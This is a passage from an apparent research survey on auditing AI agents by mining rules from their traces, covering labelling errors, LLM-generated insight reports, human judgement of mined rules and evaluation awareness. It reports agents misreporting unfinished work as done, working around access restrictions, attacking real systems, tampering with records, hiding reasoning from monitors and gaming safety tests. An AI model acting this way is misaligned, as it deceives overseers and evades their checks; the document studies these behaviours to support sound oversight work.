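The same problem could arise less visibly in ATLAS. The language model that assigns the labels is given the whole run, and some of its labels describe how useful a result was, so it might label a result useful because the run later succeeded. A mined rule that useful discoveries lead to success would then partly reflect how the labels were assigned. In the shop, a labeller given the whole conversation might write "customer satisfied" only where the agent later closed the ticket, which would produce a rule that tickets always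 get closed when the customer is satisfied. An auditor can prevent this by showing the labeller only the steps up to the one it is labelling.

Ordinary labelling errors matter too. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their program's labels for 500 steps with the consensus of six language models. Where the models reached a consensus, the program agreed with it on the kind of operation 82.4% of the time. If each label independently had an 82.4% chance of being right, both labels in a two-event rule would be right only 68% of the time. The program may do better on typical steps, because the sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous ones. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a program labels every identity check by phone as an ordinary message, the agent will seem to skip the check for every customer it verifies that way.

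Simplifying a finished diagram can hide details, as coarse labels can. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues reduced one chain from 41 states to 7 by deleting unlikely arrows and merging states that formed loops. One merged group consisted mainly of exploration but also contained a step that mattered for success.

An auditor can mine the same log with several sets of labels and distrust any rule that appears with only one set. This helps expose rules that are artifacts of the labels, but it could also lead the auditor to discard a real rule that only one set can express. To find a rule that none of the sets can express, the auditor would have to read some raw messages.

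## Plain-language rules written by a language model from agents' logs

Some rules are visible only in the raw messages. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a programming agent that had to convert a set of tests to a new format. It deleted a test that it couldn't convert, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests were converted. A log of tool calls would show only an edit followed by a message. Stating the rule that the agent presents unfinished work as finished requires comparing what the agent told the user with what it did.

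Language models can now make such comparisons across thousands of runs. They write candidate rules as sentences and count how often each one holds. The rules are not limited to a fixed set of event labels, but each count depends on a language model's judgement.

### How the Insights Generator works

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, divide the work among several copies of one language model, Claude Opus 4.6, each with different instructions:

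1. A person asks a question about a set of traces, such as how failed runs differ from successful ones.
2. A coordinator sends out "scouts". Each scout reads a sample, typically 50 to 200 traces, and proposes hypotheses. Scouts also look for steps that the agent left out. A search can't find missing text, so the scout imagines what the agent would have written if it had taken the step, searches for that, and looks at the runs without it.
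3. The coordinator gives each promising hypothesis to an "investigator". A smaller model reads the traces and records the relevant features in a table, and the investigator compares groups of traces with ordinary code.
4. The investigator marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. It attaches at least eight pieces of evidence, each with a trace's identifier, a quotation and an explanation.
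5. The coordinator sends out more scouts or investigators if it sees gaps, then writes a report from the confirmed findings.

In the shop, a scout might propose that the agent offers vouchers when customers sound annoyed. The smaller model would then mark each of the 100 runs for annoyance and for a voucher. If 48 of 50 annoyed customers got an offer, compared with 32 of the other 50, the investigator would probably confirm the rule. (If the smaller model can see the voucher when it judges the customer's mood, the label may create the rule.)

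One finding concerns an agent that answered difficult exam questions. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers for which it used Python, the code ran without errors but modelled the problem wrongly. The agent's cross-checks never caught this because they tested whether the calculation was consistent without testing whether it suited the problem.

The investigators test each hypothesis on the full set of traces, including those that suggested it. The three sets contained only 236 to 296 traces each, so a scout could have read most of a set before proposing a hypothesis, leaving few unread traces to test it on. The investigators' instructions also call for p-values without mentioning a correction for the number of hypotheses tried.

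### Whether the reports help engineers

Manglik and colleagues gave twelve professional engineers an hour and a half each to improve the harness of an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six worked from a report by the Insights Generator and six from a report by Claude Code, which split the work between scouts and investigators in the same way but had no shared table of features. The engineers didn't know which tool had written their report. The original agent solved 27.0% of 100 new tasks. After the engineers' changes, the average was 43.2% in the Claude Code group and 57.4% in the Insights Generator group, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 25).

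Everyone in each group read the same report, so the experiment was more a comparison of two reports than of the tools that produced them. On a harder set of legal, banking and consulting tasks, sixteen other engineers achieved much less. Agents from engineers who read the Insights Generator report solved 20.5% of the tasks, and agents from those who read the other report solved 18.4%. The original agent solved 19.4%.

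The experiment with engineers had no group that worked without a report, but an automated version included that comparison. A coding agent that saw neither traces nor a report raised the spreadsheet score from about 42% to 78%. With Insights Generator reports, it reached 84%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on anything learned from the traces. On the harder tasks, the best version built with the reports solved 42 of 144, but the version selected using the researchers' validation tasks solved only 28, fewer than the original version's average of 31.

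A report can be very useful and still contain nothing about the agent's goals. One finding was that the spreadsheet agent entered formulas with a tool that stored them as text instead of calculating them, which accounted for 84% of the failures in that round. Fixing this helps a great deal, but the finding shows only that the agent misunderstood a tool.

The researchers also asked twelve experts to rate 23 findings from the two reports. The average ratings were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement), so their ratings are not enough to determine which report was more accurate.

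### Invented, vague and expected patterns

With a large enough budget, the Insights Generator seldom cited traces that did not exist. All 951 traces it cited for the spreadsheet and exam tasks existed, and every count the researchers could check against the records was right. Its quotations were less reliable. Only 62% matched the cited trace word for word for the spreadsheet tasks, and 41% for the exam questions, though the rest may be paraphrases. When Manglik and colleagues limited spending to $10 per report on the harder tasks, the tool used no investigators, and 18% of the traces it cited did not exist.

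A real citation may still not support the finding. The researchers had a language model read up to three of the traces cited for each of 532 findings from five tools, and it rated about 82% of the findings as fully supported. At that rate, a report with eleven findings would contain about two that the cited evidence doesn't fully support. The true share of such findings could be higher, because the same model wrote the findings and may have repeated its misreadings when it checked them.

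Language models compared reports with and without the unsupported findings, and preferred the reports that included them in 13 of 16 rounds. A developer who improves such a tool by asking a language model which report is better may therefore end up with more unsupported rules.

Other rules are so vague that they would fit almost any log, such as "The agent sometimes fails to check its work." To count how often agents oversell their success, Zhang turned a description of this behaviour into a rubric with a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples. A language model then applied the rubric to real programming sessions and flagged borderline cases. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset, but in only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. The two sets of sessions involved different models and users, so even a precise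 rule may fit one set of logs but not another.

The model that proposes the rules also has expectations about how agents fail. The coding agent that improved the spreadsheet harness without seeing a trace must have relied on such expectations, and at first they helped. Then it added an instruction to write a best estimate instead of leaving a cell empty. Some cells were supposed to be empty, and in one trial the score fell from 80% to 58%. Such expectations could also lead a scout to interpret an ambiguous trace as a familiar failure. An auditor could measure the problem by shuffling the success and failure labels before running the tool. Any difference the tool then confirmed between runs labeled as successes and runs labeled as failures would be spurious.

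Different tools also report different patterns. Manglik and colleagues pooled the spreadsheet findings from all the tools and grouped those that described the same thing, which gave 50 patterns. The Insights Generator had reported only 12 of them, although every tool had the same traces and the same question. A log can contain many patterns, so the other 38 may also be correct, and a pattern's absence from one report is weak evidence that it is absent from the log. The researchers ran each tool three times on two of the sets and published average scores, which don't measure how often a tool repeats its own findings. An auditor could run a tool several times and keep the findings that recur, but these would include any mistake that the model makes every time.

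### Traits that stay with a model

In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that belong to a model rather than to its task or harness. They collected 345,667 traces from 21 public benchmarks and analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models in 50 harnesses. A language model labelled each step by purpose, such as planning, reasoning or executing, and a word-counting program measured the agent's language. This gave 318 features, such as how often planning follows an evaluation or how often the agent writes "we".

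The researchers then estimated the average effect of each task and harness on each feature and subtracted it. A feature counted as a trait if it passed three tests:

- It was stable across different runs of the same model on the same type of task (a reliability of at least 0.7).
- Models that scored high on one type of task tended to score high on others (an average correlation of at least 0.3).
- At least 10% of the remaining variation lay between models, as opposed to between runs of the same model.

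Seventy-nine features passed. A factor analysis, which groups features that rise and fall together, reduced them to six traits. A "planful" model, for example, writes out what it will do next at almost every step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most planful and GPT-5.1 the least.

These traits are only somewhat consistent across a model's tasks. For the features that passed, the average correlation between types of task ranged from 0.30 to 0.73. Differences between models accounted for 24% of the variation in how much of a run the agent spent planning, so most of the variation was between runs of the same model. A single run is therefore weak evidence of a model's tendency, which is better estimated by averaging over many runs.

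The evidence that traits persist across harnesses is weaker. Subtracting a harness's average effect works if the harness changes every model by the same amount, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did not respond equally when Badertdinov and Golubev moved each to its developer's harness. Zhao and colleagues repeated their whole analysis leaving out one type of task at a time, but not one harness at a time. The two traits based on actions hardly changed when they left out a type of task.

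The labels also don't fully justify the names of the traits. A person and the language model both labelled 56 steps, and their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For planning it was 0.22, and the language model applied that label twice as often as the person did. If an agent's writing style causes the same labelling error in every run, the error will look like a stable trait. The planful score also depends on what the agent writes down, so an agent whose reasoning is missing from the log will seem to plan less.

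A personality questionnaire given to the models could not have replaced these measurements, because the correlations between the six traits and the models' answers averaged only 0.11, ignoring sign. But even a perfectly measured trait of this kind describes how an agent works, not what it pursues, since a planful agent could be planning to help the customer or to deceive them.

### Subtracting the instructions

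An auditor can shorten a list of mined rules by removing those that the agent's instructions explain. To do this, the auditor needs a list of the instructed rules. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience*, can extract these from the prompt. For the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may write and 36 about the order of its steps. A language model then checks the traces against the rules for about two cents per trace.

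The researchers applied AgentPex to 424 traces from three models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect outcome score in 58 runs but broke at least one instructed rule in 48 of them (83%). Most of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs were minor, with 449 consisting of writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. People checked 13 reported violations by hand and found that all were real, but a sample this small is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%.

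Suppose the shop's prompt tells the agent to check identity before refunds, close every ticket and use a calculator for all sums. Comparing these instructions with four mined rules gives:

| Mined rule | Instruction | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks identity before a refund | Check identity before a refund | Sets the rule aside, because the instruction could explain it |
| The agent closes the ticket | Close every ticket | Sets the rule aside for the same reason |
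| The agent adds up refunds without the calculator | Use the calculator for all sums | Asks why the agent breaks the instruction |
| The agent offers a voucher to annoyed customers | None | Asks where the rule comes from |

The last two rows are the ones to investigate, but they are not a list of goals. If the prompt also says to keep customers satisfied, the vouchers may be the agent's way of doing that. The voucher rule would still stay on the list, because AgentPex extracts only explicit rules. A rule can also stay on the list because the harness enforces it, even though the prompt doesn't mention it. The agent may skip the calculator because the sum is easy for it.

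Claude has a habit of combining text with a tool call. The prompt forbids this, so no instruction explains it. The habit seems to depend on the model, since GPT-4.1 combined the two 29 times and o4-mini never did. A rule describing the habit would therefore remain after every subtraction, but it would not be evidence of what Claude is pursuing.

Subtraction can remove real goals as well. If the prompt tells an agent to check identity, subtraction removes that rule from the agent's list even if the agent would have checked without being told. Comparing models can recover some of this information. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without the required authentication, while the other two models never did. The harness evidently allowed those changes, so it probably wasn't what made the other models authenticate customers first. The remaining possible explanations are their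 instructions, which o4-mini also had, and something about the models themselves.

An outside auditor may not have the prompt. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool designed for that situation, which summarises rules from normal tool-call traces and flags runs that depart from those rules. In two simulated workplaces, each with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs, it reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. But like a specification miner, the tool treats common behaviour as correct, so if the shop's agent nearly always skipped the calculator, the tool might flag a run where the agent used it.

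### Working around restrictions

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) draws a readable pattern from real logs of what Anthropic's models did during tests and internal work. It groups the unintended actions into four kinds: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

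This is closer to evidence of a goal than a rule about planning or formatting. When its usual method failed, Claude found another, as an agent with a goal would. But it seems to have been pursuing the task it was given. Setting aside what the instructions explain leaves only the fact that the restriction didn't stop it. Claude may have mistaken the restriction for a technical fault, learned in training that persistence is rewarded, or understood that the restriction was deliberate and given the task more weight. An auditor could replay the cases with an added message that the restriction is deliberate. If Claude then stopped, the first explanation would be the most likely.

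The review also can't show how often Claude works around restrictions, because it collected only cases in which something had gone wrong. Suppose Claude met 5,000 restrictions and stopped at 99% of them. The review would contain only the 50 cases in which it didn't stop. Not every incident fits the pattern, either. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, leaving the name and contact fields empty. Claude invented the tip, and there was no obvious restriction to work around.

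In some earlier and more serious incidents, Anthropic's models attacked real systems during security exercises. Anthropic found these incidents by searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic tested a rival explanation, that the models attacked only because they believed nothing was real, by editing one transcript to make it clearer that this was not a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so the belief in a simulation doesn't fully explain the behaviour, at least in that transcript. The models never departed from the exercises they had been given, and some tried to stop, which is evidence against a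 separate, hidden goal.

Many of these incidents happened during tests, and agents may respond to restrictions differently in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and true and false descriptions had opposite effects. A rule mined from test logs may therefore depend partly on what the agent thought the test was about, and could overstate how often the agent works around restrictions in real use.

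## Whether people can read and judge the rules

People usually mine rules from an agent's traces because a person can read the rules, but few researchers have checked that people read them correctly. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, reviewed 25 papers that described temporal-logic rules as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on readers other than its authors. When researchers have run such tests, readers have often approved rules that were wrong.

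### Judging whether a rule is true

Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, asked 30 students to judge invariants that Daikon had mined from three small Java programs. Each student spent 20 to 25 minutes with one program and wrote five rules about it. The student then judged between 84 and 127 mined rules on paper, with less than 45 seconds for each. The researchers told the students to treat the program as correct, so a rule was wrong only if the code could break it. To find the right answers, they checked each rule against 100,000 random tests and a further 24 hours of random testing, then examined by hand the rules that no test had broken.

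Depending on the program and the group, the students misclassified an average of 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect rules and 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct ones. (The paper's introduction gives 39.8% as the upper figure for correct rules, but its table of results supports the 31.7% in the abstract.) For one program, a stack, Daikon returned 55 correct rules and 30 incorrect ones. The average undergraduate misjudged about 14 of the correct rules and 18 of the incorrect ones. Keeping only the rules that student judged correct would have reduced the share of incorrect rules from 35% to about 30% and discarded a quarter of the correct rules.

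One incorrect rule concerned a procedure that returns the top item on the stack, or the special value "null" if the stack is empty. The rule was that the result is null exactly when the stack is empty. The programmer probably intended this, but another program can put a null on the stack, and the procedure then returns null even though the stack isn't empty. Most of the incorrect rules that nearly everyone accepted also had an exception in some rare case that the reader didn't expect.

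Most of the rules, however, were easy for some students and hard for others. Neither the students' grades or experience nor the length of the rule predicted their mistakes. A miner therefore can't prevent these mistakes by leaving out one type of rule.

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found much the same with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each judged ten assertions, which are rules that a program checks as it runs. Language models had written the assertions, and half were wrong. The programmers recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

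The most extreme case involved a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1], but the incorrect assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw that assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Programmers who rejected an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97 seconds.

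Some of the assertions came with a plain-language explanation. Explanations gave no overall benefit, even when they were accurate. Accuracy was 54.3% when the explanation left out part of what the assertion required and 62.7% when there was no explanation. That difference could be chance, but incomplete explanations did significantly worse than accurate ones, and they raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25. Tools that present their findings as sentences carry a similar risk, because readers may judge whether a sentence sounds right instead of whether it matches the evidence.

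### Judging whether a rule is enough

A rule can be true of an agent and still permit something harmful. Siu and colleagues tested whether people notice this. They used signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical thresholds to LTL. The 62 participants saw maps of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a rule for the blue team, and decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey it.

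Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%. But in half of the cases the correct answer was that every plan won, so a person who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%, better than the average participant.

The participants tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right about rules that guaranteed a win and usually wrong about rules that permitted a loss. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations, respectively). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering the other plans that the rule allowed.

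Readers can make the same mistake with the shop's identity rule. "Check, refund, close" satisfies the rule, as a reader would expect, but so does "check, refund, refund", even if the second refund is for somebody else's order. A reader who imagines only the proper run will not notice that the rule also permits this one.

Changing the format did not significantly help. Participants did about as well with formulas as with decision trees or indented English text, although they preferred the English. People who knew more about formal logic scored somewhat higher, but the 13 participants most familiar with it were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

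### How much a reader's approval is worth

Kaufman and Murali's programmers approved 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, one such approval multiplies the odds that a rule is correct by about 1.45 (0.739/0.510). If half the rules on a list are correct, a rule has a 59% chance of being correct after one reader approves it, and a 68% chance after two readers approve it independently. In practice, the gain from a second reader would probably be smaller, because readers tend to miss the same errors, as 90% of them did with the two lists.

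This is a serious weakness for an audit, because readers are worst at spotting the errors an audit is meant to catch. If an auditor approves a false rule, the company may believe its agent has a limit it doesn't have, whereas wrongly rejecting a true rule usually just leads to some extra checking. Leaning towards approval makes sense when most of the rules are correct, as they were on Daikon's lists, but people still leaned that way in the other two experiments, where half of the rules were bad.

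None of these people was auditing an agent, and an auditor's task is easier in some ways and harder in others. A program can count how many recorded runs satisfy a formula, so an auditor need not do that by eye. But the auditor has to judge whether the labels mean what they seem to mean, whether the rule will hold in new situations, and whether a goal explains it. The students and programmers had the complete code, which was enough to settle whether a rule was true, but nobody can settle a question about a language model's goals by reading its code. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which came closer to that question, people usually failed to recognise a model's objective from examples of its behaviour.

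A professional auditor can spend hours on a single rule, run new tests and ask colleagues. Siu and colleagues paid 67 cents for each right answer. They caution against using their figures to predict how well people would check real robots.

### Help from a checker

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Nimmer and Ernst asked 41 experienced programmers to add rules to a program until the checker ESC/Java could verify that it would not crash. Some started with Daikon's rules already in the code and had to delete the wrong ones, which most of them said was easy. Even those whose rules came from very poor tests took no longer than people without Daikon, and left no more errors in their final answers.

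Excluding one program that nobody finished, 71% of the programmers with help from Daikon or a similar tool succeeded, compared with 36% of those without. Everyone who started with rules from Daikon's best tests succeeded.

The two results are compatible because Nimmer and Ernst's programmers had ESC/Java to warn them about rules that might be wrong. They only had to understand the warnings, whereas Staats and colleagues' students had to find the errors unaided.

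There was one exception, in a program that stores items in trees. The weaker tests happened to give every parent item a lower number than its child, and Daikon turned this into rules. Some programmers believed them because the textbook diagrams they had received showed the same pattern, and they spent time trying to get the checker to verify the rules.

An auditor could get similar help with the harness, which is ordinary code. For the model, the nearest substitute is a program that tests each mined rule on new runs and shows the auditor any run that breaks it. The auditor then doesn't have to think of counterexamples, provided the new runs contain some. The spurious £50 limit on refunds would survive if the new runs also lacked expensive products and the auditor thought of the shop as selling cheap items like kettles.

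### Training and practice

People might do better with practice, but general experience doesn't seem to be enough. In Kaufman and Murali's study, neither years of programming nor experience with assertions predicted accuracy. Siu and colleagues suggest training closer to that of auditors and lawyers, who learn to look for ways around a rule, but they did not test this.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested one form of practice in *STL*, a follow-up to the capture-the-flag experiment. They asked 55 people whether a rule guaranteed a win, this time with only "valid" and "invalid" as possible answers. One group just answered. The other two had to draw three winning paths for the blue player that obeyed the rule before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". One of these two groups also received automatic feedback on whether its paths obeyed the rule.

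Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the three groups did not differ significantly. The exercise may have been too easy to satisfy, because three winning paths don't show that every path wins. The scoring may also have hidden some benefit, because people in the feedback group could give up on a question and guess, and the researchers counted all those guesses as wrong.

Evidence from people who learned to predict a robot is more encouraging. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, showed participants how a simulated robot moved through several grids, then asked them to predict its path in new ones. The robot's reward function gave weight to things like avoiding mud, which appeared as plain yellow squares so that participants couldn't rely on common sense. Participants who corrected examples of wrong behaviour and explained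 their reasoning aloud remembered the robot's behaviour better. The participants who predicted best worked out what the robot valued, roughly as inverse reinforcement learning does. That approach suits a robot that maximises a reward, as this one did, but could mislead someone about an agent that acts from habit.

A company could measure how well its auditors judge rules by planting some it knows to be false in the lists they review. As with planted objectives, it would need to plant many false rules to get a precise estimate.

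### Runs that separate rival rules

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, avoid asking people to judge formulas at all. Their tool, PICK, helps someone who knows what rule they want but may not be able to write or read it in a formal language:

1. The user describes the rule in ordinary words.
2. A language model turns the description into several candidate formulas, usually about four.
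3. A program looks for short, concrete cases on which the candidates disagree, and shows the user two at a time.
4. The user accepts or rejects each case, or answers "unsure". Accepting a case counts against every candidate that forbids it, and rejecting a case counts against every candidate that allows it.
5. A candidate drops out after two counts against it. The process ends when one candidate with enough support remains, or none does.

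Requiring two counts makes PICK more forgiving than Roy and Huang's learner, in which a single wrong answer can delete the right rule.

One task in the evaluation was to express the rule that whenever a red light is on, a blue light is on then or later. The correct formula was G(red → F blue). Another candidate, red → F blue, applies only to the first step. A sequence in which the red light first comes on at the second step and the blue light never comes on satisfies the wrong formula but breaks the correct one. Someone who can't read either formula can still see that this sequence breaks the rule.

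Prasad and colleagues recruited 50 people online for each version of the experiment. A control group picked a formula from a list without seeing any cases. The others used PICK, either with the candidate formulas visible or with them hidden. The tasks involved regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, and access policies, which determine who may do what with a file or a computer. The table shows how many people reached the right answer:

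| Task | Control group | PICK, formulas visible | PICK, formulas hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was correct) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy for servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

PICK did better in every row. Both versions were significantly better than the control for the strings, the dates and the accounts policy. Only one version was for the times, and only one for the grades policy. The differences for variable names and servers could be due to chance. Even with PICK, between 16% and 42% of people got each task wrong.

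The result for dates is particularly relevant to mining because a miner's list may not contain the right rule. The correct response in that task was to reject every candidate, and PICK's users did so far more often than the control group. Some of that advantage may come from a general tendency to reject candidates, since PICK's users were also two to four times as likely as the control group to end up with no rule on the access policies, where a correct candidate was always available. For an auditor, though, ending up with no rule is usually safer than trusting a wrong one.

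Prasad and colleagues compared PICK's users, who were not assumed to know linear temporal logic, with trained people from two earlier studies. PICK's users were right 56.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% and 44.0% for the trained people. But the trained people had written their own formulas, which is harder than choosing among candidates, and PICK's users did significantly better on only one of the three problems. PICK's users who reached the right formula typically judged between 8 and 16 cases.

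PICK's results look better than those of Hurley and colleagues, although both experiments used concrete examples. One likely reason is that Hurley and colleagues' participants had to invent their own examples, and people may think first of ones that fit what they already believe. PICK's program instead searches for cases on which the candidates disagree. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

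PICK tests whether a formula matches what a person means, not whether an agent follows it. An auditor could still use the method to check how well they understand a mined rule. The shop's auditor might describe the identity rule as "the agent checks identity before every refund", and then see the run "check, refund, refund". If the auditor rejects that run because the second refund had no separate check, the mined formula is weaker than they thought. They would then need to search the log for such runs, or stage a conversation with two refunds, to find out what the agent does.

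The method also needs cases that a person can judge quickly. Prasad and colleagues did not apply PICK to database queries, partly because a user would have to compare the results with the underlying tables. An agent's full trace would be similarly hard to judge because it contains long messages and tool results. Showing only the event labels would make the run short enough to judge, but the person would not see any details the labels omit.

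## When the agent or its developer has reason to shape the traces

A reader may understand a mined rule and still draw the wrong conclusion if the traces are unrepresentative. The miners described so far assume that whoever produced the traces paid no attention to the audit. That assumption was safe for the window programs that Ammons and colleagues studied, which could not detect that they were being recorded. A language model may detect it, and its developer may know which rules an auditor will look for.

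### What miners take for granted

Rule mining relies on the audited runs resembling the agent's other runs. If the shop's agent checks identity in staged conversations but not with real customers, every staged run supports the false rule that it always checks. More staged runs would not help, because the 3/n bound applies only to refunds like those in the log.

A developer can cause the same problem by choosing which runs to hand over. If the agent skipped the check in 100 of 1,000 refunds, the developer could supply 300 clean ones, and the auditor would calculate a limit of 1% when the true rate was 10%. An auditor who draws runs at random from the full log avoids this, but outside evaluators often depend on the developer for access. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, based its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2's research abilities partly on information from Anthropic.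 Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Another assumption is that the event labels capture what matters. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) audit logs by having a language model label the events and an ordinary program check whether the sequence breaks a temporal rule. This detected violations better than asking a language model to judge the whole log, and even small labelling models did as well as leading models acting as judges. But the program can't correct a wrong label. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treat their counts of cheating in tests as lower bounds because the program that labels the cheating may miss some.

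Finally, miners assume that the record is complete and that the agent didn't write it. The harness usually records the tool calls, but the agent writes its own messages and reasoning. In an informal test reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code. The differences changed what the solutions did, so labels based on its descriptions would have been wrong.

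Records can have unintended gaps. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had attacked real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only while gathering material for METR.

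OpenAI reported that its agents have also tried to change their own records, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agents' written reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence of successful tampering with it.

### Evidence that models notice tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

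Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise tests, to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are among the models with this ability, according to research described in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

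Runs counted in the 96% figure may still be representative, because a model can consider that it is in a test and dismiss the idea, or believe it and behave as usual. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls the second possibility "evaluation invariance" and argues that Anthropic has published far more about how often its models notice tests than about how noticing affects their behavior.

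Anthropic's audit contains some evidence that awareness of a test affects a model's choices. An investigator with tools for inspecting the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored how strongly this awareness was connected to the model's choices. The judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5. These figures don't show whether the choices became better or worse.

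Two experiments on telling models about a test seem to disagree. In Hsu and Arnesen's, only a description of the test's purpose made a significant difference, and the gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about that purpose. In peralice's, one added line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but reduced it only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

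The two results may be compatible. The added line described the environment as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which reveals some of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it is a test. The results also came from different models, and peralice describes the work as very tentative. If the effect is real, mining the traces would show that Fable 5.2 avoids the shortcut in 93% of runs with the line and 66% without it.

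A model's stated belief that it is in a test may not explain what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during a security exercise. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

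If the labels are right, a rule mined from tests still describes those tests correctly, but it may not hold elsewhere. Suppose that in 96 of 100 test runs the shop's agent considers that it may be in a test, and that it checks identity before a refund in all 100. Only four runs show what it does when the thought doesn't arise, and four refunds with the check done are consistent with a skip rate of up to 53% in such runs. The auditor would also need to know how often the agent has the same thought in ordinary work. If the thought is just as common there, the tests may be more representative than they seem.

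The auditor also can't assume that a model failed to notice a test just because its trace doesn't mention one. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. Newer models can also solve longer problems without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

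This uncertainty makes good behaviour hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

### Training on the rules

A developer can also change what a miner finds by training the agent to follow particular rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses one set of temporal rules to score finished runs, block forbidden tool calls and train a model. People or programs write these rules in advance rather than mining them from traces, but a miner could later find the same rules in the trained model's traces.

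Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all the rules)

Suppose the shop gives a weight of 3 to checking identity before a refund, 1 to closing the ticket and 1 to using the calculator. A run that breaks only the calculator rule scores 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. This partial credit is useful in training because it lets a model improve gradually.

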